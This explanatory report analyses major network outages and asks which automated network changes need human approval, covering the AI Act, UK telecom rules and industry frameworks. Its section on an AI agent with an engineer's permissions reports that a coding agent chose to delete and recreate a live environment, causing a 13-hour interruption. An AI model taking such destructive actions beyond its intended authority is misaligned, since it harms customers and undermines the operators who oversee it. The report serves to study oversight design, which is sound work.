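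Three peer reviews missed the problem with the firewall upgrade, according to coverage of Kerry Schott's independent review that TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, republished. None of the six earlier upgrades in the programme had involved isolating anything, so anyone who compared the plans could have noticed that this one did. Nokia also rated the work as having "no impact", so it did not go to the senior board that examines risky changes.

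If three reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of catching an error and work independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But if they all check the steps against the same outdated procedure, the second and third may catch almost nothing that the first missed. Optus and Nokia had plenty of approvals, but they seem to have lacked a reviewer who began by asking what would happen to the calls.

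Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) criticises the Schott review for listing ten mistakes by engineers, when the technology industry at least aims for reviews that don't assign blame. The criticism has some force, because a list of mistakes doesn't explain why each decision looked reasonable at the time and tends to lead to more rules of the kind people had already failed to follow. Schott did consider working conditions, though, and suggested that poor morale in the contractor's offshore operations may have discouraged staff from challenging errors.

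Telstra's outage on 8 July 2026 is harder to blame on a wrong risk rating, because Telstra had put the change in its highest risk category. Technicians in Melbourne replaced the chassis of a server that supplies the time to other equipment. When they switched the server back on at 2:50 a.m., its satellite-timing card reset and began sending out a date in 2006. The wrong date spread through the mobile core, security certificates became invalid, and phones could not register. At the peak, the outage affected about 45 per cent of calls and data sessions. Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage* puts the number of affected customers at 8.8 million.

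The technicians followed the documented procedure, as Telstra told a Senate inquiry, but the documents didn't match the actual network. The card needed a software update to handle a known flaw that could shift the date by 1,024 weeks, almost twenty years. Telstra had considered the update and set it aside because it wasn't using the card as a source of time. In October 2025, engineers trying to fix a connection fault switched the card on and didn't properly record the change, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). Nobody revisited the earlier risk assessment.

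*Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned from Technology Audit Partners, found that staff had not checked the equipment beforehand, that the technical review of the procedure was inadequate and that approval was local. A stricter review might still have failed, because the server's configuration was recorded only on the server itself. A senior engineer reading the paperwork in head office would have seen a routine power repair, and would have had to ask for a reading from the live device to learn the configuration.

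Nobody checked afterwards that the server was giving the right date, either. That check takes seconds and requires no judgement, so software could have run it and kept the server disconnected until the server passed.

### When software makes or spreads the error

The AWS outage of October 2025 is the only one of the six that software started by itself. It began in the system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the planner, keeps writing new plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two enactors collided:

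1. Enactor A confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B applied one of them quickly and began deleting old plans.
3. Enactor A, relying on the check it had made at the start, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. Enactor B's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use. The service's address no longer led to any machine, and the automation could not repair it.

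Requiring an engineer to approve each plan would have done little to prevent the outage, because every plan was presumably sound when the planner wrote it and the engineer would have had no reason to reject one. The fault occurred because the automation acted on an out-of-date check, so waiting for approval could even have made it more likely. A better safeguard would repeat the check immediately before each change and refuse to delete any plan in use. AWS switched off this automation worldwide after the outage and said it would fix the fault and add protections before turning it back on.

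Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance, with a command meant to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. A bug kept an audit tool from blocking it, as Facebook (2021) explained the next day. The outage lasted nearly six hours and affected 3.5 billion users, according to Reuters figures in *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026).

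Facebook's account doesn't say whether a person also approved the command. If someone did, they might have mistaken it for a harmless measurement. Experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM thought the network's design was a bigger cause than the bug. One of them, Johnny Young, a cybersecurity specialist formerly at IBM, found it alarming that a single router command could take down everything. On that view, Facebook needed a limit, enforced separately from the audit tool, on how much of the backbone any command could disconnect.

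Automation then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which give other computers the addresses of its services, withdraw from the internet if they can't reach a data centre. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But when the backbone failed, the name servers at every site withdrew, so other computers could no longer look up Facebook's addresses even though the servers were still running.

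The same thing happened on a smaller scale at AWS, where a backlog left newly started machines without working network connections. Automatic health checks repeatedly removed equipment, some of it healthy, from service and then restored it, which left some customers with too little capacity. At Telstra, the time servers could take the date from whichever source seemed most stable. They had begun copying from one another in a circle, so the fact that most of them reported the year as 2006 was no evidence that it was correct.

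In each of these cases, a rule that worked for one faulty device did harm when many devices followed it at once. Testing one device at a time would not reveal the problem. AWS plans to cap how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which would limit the damage even if the checks were wrong.

At Optus, automation hid the fault because ordinary calls failed only briefly when engineers shut the gateway, then moved automatically to other gateways. Emergency calls needed a new registration each time, and only 150 of 605 attempts connected. Optus monitored emergency calls as a nationwide total, so the failures in one part of the country didn't stand out.

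An earlier safety fix probably contributed. Phones that can't reach Optus should try another operator's network. Optus had cut the time a phone spends trying to connect, from as much as 600 seconds to 10, because the regulator was worried about a phone model that couldn't retry emergency calls. The review found that the shorter timer appeared to make phones less likely to switch networks, and Optus has since restored the longer setting.

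### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

The published accounts of these six outages don't mention AI agents. The best-known case involving one happened at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a system that customers used. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

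Amazon disputed that AI was to blame and attributed the disruption to user error and misconfigured access controls, which gave the engineer involved broader permissions than intended. The company also described the event as very limited, affecting one service in one region.

Both versions of events could be accurate. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But people and agents may not be equally likely to choose deletion as a fix, and an operator that lets an agent use an engineer's account no longer has the engineer's judgement as a safeguard. The case supports giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, as Cui and colleagues propose for networks.

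In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, following outages in its retail business. Advanced programmers did better in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which gives some support for relying on seniority. However, the rule depends on who wrote a change and with what tools, so a junior engineer's harmless AI-assisted edit would need sign-off, while a dangerous edit typed by hand might not. Outsiders also can't tell whether the rule works without knowing how many bad changes the senior engineers have rejected.

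These Amazon cases concern cloud and retail systems, not a telecom network. They show how an agent can end up with too much authority, but they are poor evidence of how often an agent would damage a mobile core.

### Finding the fault and getting back in

People had to repair all six outages, and they often spent longer finding the fault than fixing it. Optus restored emergency calls within minutes of telling Nokia to reopen the gateway, but that was about 14 hours after Nokia had closed it. The first alert came minutes after the work began, and Nokia dismissed it as a normal effect of the change. A second came half an hour later. Checks after the work showed more calls failing, but nobody acted. Five customers rang Optus to say they couldn't reach emergency services, but the call-centre script gave staff no way to pass on their reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after the ambulance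 service contacted it at 1:31 p.m.

Telstra took more than four hours to isolate the faulty server. Patrick reports in *Telstra managers realised there was trouble* that staff monitored the relevant alarms only during business hours, and that a surge in web searches for "Telstra outage" was among the first warnings. The two engineers who knew the timing system best had started a mandatory rest break after their night's work. Other staff couldn't find out what had changed that night or whom to call.

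During the Rogers outage, engineers had to travel to the routers because the network they used to manage equipment ran over the core that had crashed. Their phones also relied on Rogers, so the company had to send out SIM cards from competitors. Rogers had made several changes the same night, which made it hard to know which one to reverse. Finding the cause took about 14 hours.

Facebook had a separate management connection, but that failed too. Its engineers had to enter the data centres in person, where security measures designed to keep intruders out slowed them down. A second connection protects an operator only if it doesn't share a hidden weakness with the first, and a drill that actually disconnects the main network is a good way to check for one.

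Reversing a change doesn't always restore service. AT&T rolled back its change in about two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 because so many phones tried to register at once. AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but by then the system that manages its servers was too backlogged to make progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers experimented cautiously before limiting new work and restarting selected machines. Facebook had practised large-scale restarts in its "storm" drills, and it brought its services back without another crash.

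AWS also provides the best example of a supervisor's stop command. At 9:36 a.m., engineers resolved the connection errors by switching off the automatic response that was removing healthy equipment. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., once the underlying problem was gone. They were able to disable this one automatic function and leave the rest running.

### Were people or machines to blame?

| Outage | First error | What automation did | Duration and reach | Approval gate |
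|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command disconnected the backbone | Failed to block the command, then withdrew the name servers | Nearly 6 hours; 3.5 billion users | An automated audit failed; a human approver might have missed the error too |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | Lowered the risk rating | About 26 hours; over 12 million customers | The low rating bypassed it; review and a laboratory test might have helped |
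| AT&T, February 2024 | Staff installed misconfigured equipment | Disconnected devices to contain the error | At least 12 hours; over 125 million devices | Staff skipped a required review, which would probably have helped |
| Optus, September 2025 | Engineers closed a gateway without diverting calls | Rerouted ordinary calls, which hid the failure of emergency calls | About 14 hours; 455 failed emergency call attempts | Three reviews missed the error, and a "no impact" rating avoided a fourth |
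| AWS, October 2025 | One program deleted a plan that another had just applied | Caused the fault and could not repair it | About 14½ hours; customers of a major US region | Approval of each plan would not have helped |
| Telstra, July 2026 | Staff restarted a server with an unrecorded setting and a missing update | Spread the wrong date | Most service back the same day, last faults fixed after three days; 8.8 million customers | Local approval let it through; a better review needed accurate records |

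Staff made the triggering change in four of the six outages, and software made it in one. Facebook's account of the other leaves open who or what issued the command. These counts are less informative than they look, because automation played a part in all six outages and people had designed the automation. Classifying the Rogers outage as human error leaves out the algorithm that removed the human check, and classifying the AWS outage as a software failure leaves out the engineers who designed a check that could go out of date.

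Planned changes are a more useful category, since maintenance or an upgrade preceded every outage in the table except the one at AWS. In a notice to the industry after the AT&T outage, the FCC (2024) also warned that changes to live networks are a recurring danger. The best practices it listed for testing and documenting these changes had all existed for almost a decade or longer. The operators' main difficulty was applying safeguards they already knew about.

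### The outages that never happened

Six outages can show how a safeguard failed, but not how often it works. Suppose an operator's reviewers examine every change and catch 95 of 100 dangerous ones. They approve the other five, which cause outages. Someone who read only the reports on those five outages might conclude that review is useless, even though it had prevented 95 others. The three missed reviews at Optus are therefore evidence of how reviews can fail, but almost no evidence of how often reviewers usually catch dangerous changes.

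The same problem distorts comparisons between people and software. Suppose software makes a million changes and causes two outages, while engineers make 10,000 changes and cause one. The software has caused twice as many outages, but engineers have caused fifty times as many per change:

Software: 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2 per million

Engineers: 1 ÷ 10,000 = 100 per million

Even this comparison would be unfair if engineers handled the riskier changes. To judge whether an approval gate helps, an operator would need to compare similar changes with and without one, and count the faults that automation repaired before customers noticed.

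The drawbacks of requiring approval are just as hard to see. If a correct repair waits an hour for a supervisor, the engineers writing the incident report will probably attribute the outage to the original fault and count the hour as part of it. Outage reports therefore tend to make missing approvals look worse than slow ones.

Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. It was obvious after the Optus outage that someone should have questioned the isolation step. But the engineers were probably looking at many small inconsistencies beforehand, most of them harmless, and a review that questioned all of them would have delayed a lot of good work.

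The public record is incomplete even for widely noticed outages. Verizon's network failed for about ten hours in January 2026, and Android Authority's *The FCC wants frustrated customers to snitch on Verizon* (2026) reports that the FCC opened an investigation. Verizon told NPR only that the cause was "a software issue", which could mean a bad update, a faulty control loop or an engineer's typing error. Detailed accounts tend to come from companies that volunteer them or are pressed for answers by regulators and politicians.

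News coverage also introduces bias by drawing attention to clusters of outages. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) considers whether faster software change could explain a run of failures in November 2026 at organisations including Microsoft, Apple and the US aviation regulator. The idea is plausible, particularly as AI speeds up programming, but a cluster alone can't establish it. Researchers would need to compare the number of changes these organisations made that week with the number they made in weeks without failures.

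Operators already have much of the missing evidence in their change records. They could publish how many proposed changes reviewers rejected, how many the software rolled back, and how many caused an incident, broken down by type of change and part of the network. Such records could have helped Rogers in 2022, because a history of deleted filters would have been a far better basis for its risk algorithm's assessment than five successful phases of an upgrade.

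## What do laws and industry rules require?

Few laws require a person to approve a network change before it happens. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI, but most network tools probably fall outside that category. UK telecom law requires two people to take part in significant changes to a network's most important functions, whether or not the operator uses AI.

### When is a network tool high-risk?

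The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A network tool therefore falls under this entry only if it is a safety component and the network counts as critical digital infrastructure.

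The first condition is that an EU country must have identified the operator as a critical entity, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Public telecom networks are eligible. Operators don't have to tell suppliers that they have been identified, so a supplier may not know that a customer will put its product to a high-risk use.

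The tool must also be a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a tool qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendments exclude tools used only for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency and automation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. This last condition could matter a great deal in a mobile network, where a failed optimisation can block an emergency call, but the regulation doesn't specify how direct the danger must be.

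An energy-saving tool that puts quiet cells to sleep is probably not high-risk. Its purpose is efficiency, and the Commission's draft lists network optimisation and load prediction among the uses outside the category. The case is harder if the tool controls a cell that provides the only coverage in a valley. If the tool wrongly leaves that cell asleep, someone there can't call an ambulance, and a lawyer could argue that the failure endangers health. The operator could weaken that argument by barring the tool from such cells.

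A fault-repair agent that returns base stations to an earlier software version is probably outside the category too, though less clearly. The draft excludes AI that manages trouble tickets or helps technicians use a maintenance guide, but those tools don't change the network. An agent that shut down overheating equipment to prevent a fire would be much closer to the Commission's example of a high-risk system, a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. An agent that repairs the core's subscriber database doesn't protect anything physical, yet its failure could cut off emergency calls across a country.

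An emergency-call routing controller is the strongest candidate of the three. If it judges how urgent calls are or which should get an ambulance first, a separate entry in Annex III makes it high-risk. Under the draft, that entry doesn't cover AI that only conveys emergency calls, even if a failure could interrupt the service. The draft also excludes from the infrastructure entry a "mere conduit", a system that passes traffic along without controlling its content or destination, but a routing controller does control the destination. Its purpose is arguably to reduce a risk to life, which would satisfy the amended definition. However, the draft requires a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and routing a call doesn't do that.

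The guidelines can't settle the question. They date from May 2026, before the amendments took effect, and no final version appears to have followed. They also aren't binding. The general chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act classifies a tool by its purpose, so adding a human approval step doesn't by itself take the tool out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts tools that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but operators can't gain this exemption by splitting a job among several agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. A closed loop that follows only rules written by engineers may not count as AI under the Act, even though it could take the same action as an AI tool, such as putting a cell to sleep.

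The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date doesn't depend on the remaining standards being published.

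Systems already in service on that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator could therefore keep an older controller outside the rules for years. It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change.

### What Article 14 asks for

The Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to it must be able to do five things:

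| Ability | Example in a NOC |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that a repair agent is weaker on core faults than on radio faults |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Checking the evidence for a diagnosis even after a month of correct ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing how often proposals with a confidence score of 90 have turned out to be right |
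| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rejecting a rollback, or restoring the newer software afterwards |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting a rollback across fifty stations without leaving one half-updated |

None of this requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A level 4 loop could comply if supervisors can monitor it, reverse its changes and stop it safely. Stopping an AI agent safely may be the hardest of these, since killing its process can leave equipment in an unknown state.

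Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. The Act requires the provider to enable supervisors to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty falls on the wrong party, because the operator controls the workload, shifts and training that help to cause the bias. The Act separately requires operators, as "deployers" of the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but that requirement doesn't mention automation bias.

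Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat issuing a notice as enough to ensure awareness. They also warn that supervisors may overcorrect, rejecting good advice because the system keeps reminding them to doubt it. In a network, that would slow repairs.

The duty will be hard to enforce because one wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias; the supervisor may have examined the evidence and still made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on the bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. Testing supervisors with planted errors would give operators better evidence than any single incident.

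### Telecom duties that apply without AI

Telecom law applies to network failures in much the same way whether a person or an AI agent causes them. In the UK, the Communications Act 2003 requires network providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures against "security compromises", which include anything that compromises a network's availability or performance. Ofcom enforces these duties and can fine an operator up to 10 per cent of its turnover.

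The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022, made under that Act, come closest to a legal requirement that a person approve changes in advance. They apply to "security critical functions", meaning those likely to have a material impact on the proper operation of the whole network or a material part of it. Before a "significant or manual" change to such a function, one authorised person must propose the change and another responsible person must approve it.

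A handover threshold at one railway station wouldn't normally meet that definition, but the core's subscriber database clearly would, so the rule fairly closely follows how much of the network a faulty change could affect. If it had applied to Rogers in 2022, the engineers who deleted the routing filter by hand would have needed a second person's approval, regardless of how the risk algorithm rated the upgrade.

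The wording treats automation more leniently than manual work. An engineer who edits one minor setting in the subscriber database by hand needs a second person, but software that makes the same edit doesn't, unless the change is significant. This is partly reasonable, because operators can test automation in advance and the rule is aimed at unauthorised access. But an operator can also reduce the number of approvals it needs by automating small changes, and how many it avoids depends largely on how it defines "significant".

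The rule is less clear about closed loops that make significant changes. The safer reading is that each significant change to these functions needs its own approval. The rule requires approval before "the change", and people who approved a loop in March can't have seen the particular change it makes in October. An operator might still argue that two people approved the changes when they approved the loop and its limits.

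The EU's NIS2 Directive requires telecom operators, among many others, to manage risks to their systems, including through incident handling, business continuity and supply-chain security. An operator's management body must approve and oversee these measures, and its members can be held liable if the operator fails to comply. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve a particular router change. National laws can be stricter.

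### A certificate for trustworthy AI

The industry is also writing its own rules. In September 2026, TM Forum urged operators to limit AI agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). The following month, it announced the Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, which it is developing with Accenture. Ten operators are founding participants, and AWS and the software company ServiceNow support the work.

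The AI governance certificate that TM Forum and Accenture are preparing will assess an operator's organisation more than its models. It is meant to measure governance maturity, staff readiness and operational accountability, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex*. Operators will also be able to compare themselves through "trust level" validations. The announcement didn't include a release date, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026), so nobody can yet judge how demanding the certificate will be.

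Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, groups the requirements into policy, people, process and platform controls. Operators are expected to produce evidence of how they apply each kind of control and how well it works. For an automated change, the evidence would cover who authorised the decision, which controls applied, how the operator monitored the system, and what record remains when several agents exchange information or act together.

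Lupo told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." An agent may repair faults without help even though its operator can't show where the model came from, what instructions the agent received, why it chose a repair or whether it stayed within its permissions. Lupo doesn't think logs are enough, because they can record an event without letting anyone reconstruct the decision. The fuller audit record that Cui and colleagues propose would come closer to what Lupo wants.

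Lupo's distinction is sound, but trust in this sense is different from reliability. For example, an operator could document every step of a repair process that often chooses the wrong remedy. The certificate will be much more useful if the evidence of how well controls work includes error rates as well as proof that the controls exist.

A hackathon in Dallas in October 2026 produced an early example of the controls TM Forum has in mind. Forty teams built safeguards for a simulated autonomous network. The winners, from Infosys, showed how to stop operations that breached preset limits and refer the decision to a person. Operators still need to test such a stop on their own equipment, because the hackathon used a simulation.

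The certificate is voluntary, so TM Forum can withhold it but can't fine an operator or order it to switch off an agent. The certificate also wouldn't establish compliance with the AI Act. The European Parliament explains that only conformity with harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal gives a high-risk system a legal presumption of compliance. A certified operator might have better records to show a regulator after an outage, but the regulator could still find that the operator broke the law.

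### Who answers for an automated change?

Regulators will usually look to the operator first, because telecom law places the duty to keep the network running on the company that provides it. Buying the software from someone else doesn't transfer that duty. The GSMA's *Building trust in the Age of AI* reports that senior staff from eight European operators, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Vodafone, met in Oslo in November 2025 and agreed that responsibility for how AI is used stays inside the operator and that human oversight remains essential. They left open who is responsible when an autonomous system makes a harmful choice.

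The vendor's duties depend largely on the contract, though the AI Act will add some for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with most of its suppliers that sets out the information, technical access and help they will give. An operator can also become the provider itself, for example by buying a general AI agent and using it to assess emergency calls. It would then take over the provider's legal duties, and the original vendor would have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The vendor would have none of these duties if it had clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system, and an operator that missed this in the contract could end up responsible for an agent it has no means of examining.

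The approving engineer is the most visible person in the record, despite having the least control over these arrangements. If an engineer receives 30 proposals an hour and each takes ten minutes to check properly, the engineer can check only six. If the engineer approves all 30 and one disconnects a city, the audit record would show a name, a time and a click, but not that there was too little time to check most of the proposals.

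In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system. An approval gate can put an engineer in this position even if nobody intended it, because investigators tend to start with whoever acted last.

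An engineer's signed approval may give the operator less legal protection than its managers expect. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a high-risk system causes harm, it will matter whether a person followed the instructions for overseeing it. But the operator must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, so a record of 30 approvals an hour could be evidence against the operator. Most network tools will probably fall outside those rules, though. The engineer could still face discipline at work while the company answers to the regulator.

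Approvals should still carry a name. An engineer who approves a dangerous change without looking at it bears some responsibility if they had the evidence, time and power to refuse. Naming the approver also lets colleagues know whom to ask when a change goes wrong at night.

An operator would have to record more than the signature to tell the two cases apart. The record could include what the screen showed, how many other proposals were waiting, how long the engineer had, and whether rejecting the change was a realistic option. It could also name the managers who set the loop's limits, decided how many engineers would be on shift, and chose what happens when nobody answers. In the night-shift example, those managers' decisions left 24 of the 30 proposals unchecked.

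## Which network decisions should need human approval?

An engineer who can check six proposals an hour shouldn't receive thirty, so the operator has to decide which ones need human review. The operator could have a supervisor approve every change an AI agent writes, or have people set the policy and let the system make individual changes. A compromise is to require approval only for the riskier actions.

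### Approving every change an AI agent writes

Cui and colleagues come closest to requiring approval for everything, since their process holds every configuration an agent writes until a supervisor approves it. Their firmest wording, however, makes human approval the final authority only for "high-impact changes". They also cover only agents built on language models, so an operator could follow their framework and still let a loop with fixed rules adjust a handover threshold without approval.

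The framework isn't the official view of the research group discussing it, either. A co-chair mistakenly approved an earlier version as a group document, according to the document history of IRTF's *A Framework for LLM-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025).

*Guarded Agentic AI Approach for Network Automation and Orchestration* (Filiposka, 2026), a set of slides for a European research-network project, similarly calls for explicit human approvals. The AI proposes a change and a way to reverse it, and a workflow engine with fixed rules enforces the process, including the approvals. Filiposka justifies these controls by saying that language models hallucinate, skip validation and take unsafe actions.

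Supervisors also know things that an agent doesn't. Suppose a customer's website receives a flood of traffic and the agent proposes a filter to block it. Cui and colleagues want a supervisor to consider whether the filter would also block legitimate users, whether the customer has a special arrangement, and what the security team knows about the attackers. Much of this information may not appear in the network's measurements.

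Another advantage of requiring human approval for every change is that nobody has to rate each change's risk, so a wrong rating can't let a change skip approval. At Rogers, an algorithm rated the deletion of a routing filter as low risk, and the change escaped closer scrutiny as a result.

The number of reviews grows as the agent becomes more useful. A supervisor with hundreds of proposals to review will probably check each one less carefully, and customers will wait longer for good repairs. The operator could cap the agent's proposals at the number its supervisors can check properly. That suits a new agent with a small job, but later the cap would lose most of the agent's benefit. Cui and colleagues list how to make review more than "a procedural confirmation" as an open research question.

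### Setting the policy and letting the system act

In *Operator-Controlled 6G*, Soldani (2026) argues that people should set objectives and the thresholds for exceptions, not approve individual decisions. Soldani's main reason is that a 6G network will produce more data, events and configuration decisions than any team can process by hand, so people will be more useful supervising the whole system.

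Soldani works for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, which already uses closed loops to detect faults, steer traffic and manage capacity. The paper cites the company's growth past 10 million subscribers as evidence that a network run this way is commercially viable. That may well be true, but subscriber numbers don't measure how often the loops make mistakes. Soldani also acknowledges that engineers still run most live 5G networks with typed commands and tickets, so the position is more a target than a description of current practice.

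The target includes checks; for example, an operator could require agents to test every significant change on a digital twin before making it. Soldani thinks that human oversight of policies and exceptions would satisfy the EU's AI Act, which is plausible because the Act doesn't require a person to approve each action.

Advocates of level 4 autonomy add that fixed rules can't handle every failure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes people from China Mobile, Huawei and Cisco, want agents that can choose a course of action when standard procedures don't apply. In *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)*, they suggest a more cautious start, with the first agents finding causes, protecting service quality and restoring service "while maintaining operational control". Where an agent runs separately from the existing network controllers, they advise leaving the controllers in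 charge of validating policy.

Soldani raises the most serious problem with this position, which is that a system can pursue its goal correctly and still do something unacceptable. It might slow ordinary customers' traffic to keep a promise to a business customer, or save energy by giving some areas worse service. Each adjustment could be within the system's limits, and no supervisor would have seen it in advance.

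Soldani proposes building minimum service levels and fairness rules into the agent's goals, which should prevent the harms that people foresee. This helps least with unforeseen failures, because nobody has written limits for them, and those are the failures Zhao and colleagues most want agents to handle.

An operator could require human approval when an agent faces an unfamiliar situation. In *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents*, Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent suspend its task and call a supervisor when a situation is ambiguous, when policies conflict or when its confidence is too low. If that supervisor can't respond, the request should go to the next person on a list. This depends on the agent recognising that it can't handle a situation, and an overconfident agent often won't.

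### Deciding action by action

Two documents from 2026 tie human involvement to risk but differ in how much approval they require. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from NGMN, an alliance led by mobile operators, sets out a plan for fault repair in which agents carry out some steps automatically and a person is in or on the loop for high-risk steps. The report doesn't define "high-risk". A person on the loop doesn't approve steps beforehand, so the plan allows some high-risk steps to go ahead without approval. The report also describes level 4 as involving people only for exceptions, so NGMN partly agrees with Soldani.

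Laurent Leboucher, who chairs NGMN and runs Orange's networks, wants people to be able to intervene when necessary. But he also expects that operators will have to take controlled risks to learn, Infocom reports.

Smith and Palin (2026), in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, are much more specific. Their Internet-Draft was an individual proposal from the networking company Arrcus, and it expired in September 2026. It covers an agent that manages a single router or switch and can change settings without approval for each change. The rules fall into thirteen areas:

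| Area | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Human authority | A person can revoke the agent's authority immediately, without giving a reason |
| Preventing harm | If the agent is unsure whether an action will help, it does nothing and calls a supervisor |
| Management access | The agent never touches the connections engineers use to reach the device |
| Minimum action | The agent changes one thing at a time and prefers the least disruptive remedy |
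| Bounded autonomy | The agent makes at most five repairs an hour by default and asks before riskier ones |
| Transparency | The log keeps everything the agent sent to the AI model and everything it received |
| Reversibility | The agent takes irreversible actions only for the most severe faults |
| Partial failure | The agent stops making repairs if it loses its AI model, its log or its means of notifying people |
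| Escalation | A supervisor takes over after three failed retries |
| AI constraints | The model can choose only from a fixed list of actions |
| Starting up | Repairs are off by default, and a person has to change two settings to enable them |
| Prohibitions | The agent never edits routing policy or runs arbitrary commands |
| Review | People review the rules after incidents, after a change of AI model and preferably every year |

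Every permitted action has a risk level. Clearing a counter is low risk because it has no lasting effect. Resetting a connection to a neighbouring router is medium risk because it causes a temporary disruption. Changing the routing metric that steers traffic onto a link is high risk. By default, the agent can take low- and medium-risk actions alone but must ask for approval before taking high-risk ones. It can't take a prohibited action even if a supervisor approves.

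This approach lets supervisors focus their limited attention on the changes that could do the most damage. Its weakness is that a rating may not reflect the actual risk. Under Smith and Palin's scheme, switching an interface off and on is medium risk whether the interface serves one shop or a city. Risk also changes with conditions. Google's *AI in SRE*, an account of how the company keeps its services running, gives the example of taking a group of servers out of use, which may be low risk on an ordinary day but high risk when demand in the region is at its peak.

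Operators can answer much of this objection by rating each action just before it runs. Google's assessment accounts for other changes in progress, current incidents and the time of day. Google Cloud describes a separate policy layer that can forbid a global restart at peak times or require two people to approve it, even if the command is valid. If the software can't rate an action, the safest default is to ask for human approval. Bilal and colleagues similarly recommend giving an agent less autonomy when tests cover the affected settings poorly.

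Risk ratings will still sometimes be wrong, as they were at Rogers, but deciding by risk is the most practical of the three positions, partly because it can include the other two. An operator can require approval for everything a new agent does, and later set only the policy for small changes the agent has handled well.

### What makes a change risky?

Blast radius comes first because it determines how bad the worst case is. The operator should count the customers who could lose service, which can differ greatly from the number of devices involved. A change to one subscriber database can affect more people than a change to a thousand rural cells. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents in very large networks, caps how many devices or services a single action can affect. Because many small actions can add up, it also limits how many devices can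 be changing at the same time.

A rollback can restore a network's settings but can't undo consequences such as a failed emergency call, so reversibility should be judged on both. How long the rollback takes also matters.

Urgency is a reason to act without approval. Smith and Palin tell an agent to do nothing when in doubt, arguing that leaving a fault until a person responds usually does less harm than a wrong repair. That is sensible when service is only slightly degraded, but less convincing when a base station is already down, because a failed restart may do little further harm and waiting keeps customers disconnected.

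A change is novel if it differs from earlier changes that went well, or if the network is in a different condition than it was for those changes. Bilal and colleagues note that engineers also consider whether similar changes have caused incidents. These comparisons have to be with similar work, and the earlier phases of Rogers' upgrade were not similar enough to the later work.

Good evidence is recent and comes from more than one source. Ma and colleagues would have an agent check that its data is recent before it acts. When the evidence is poor, an approval step may not help because the supervisor sees the same bad data, so someone has to take new measurements first.

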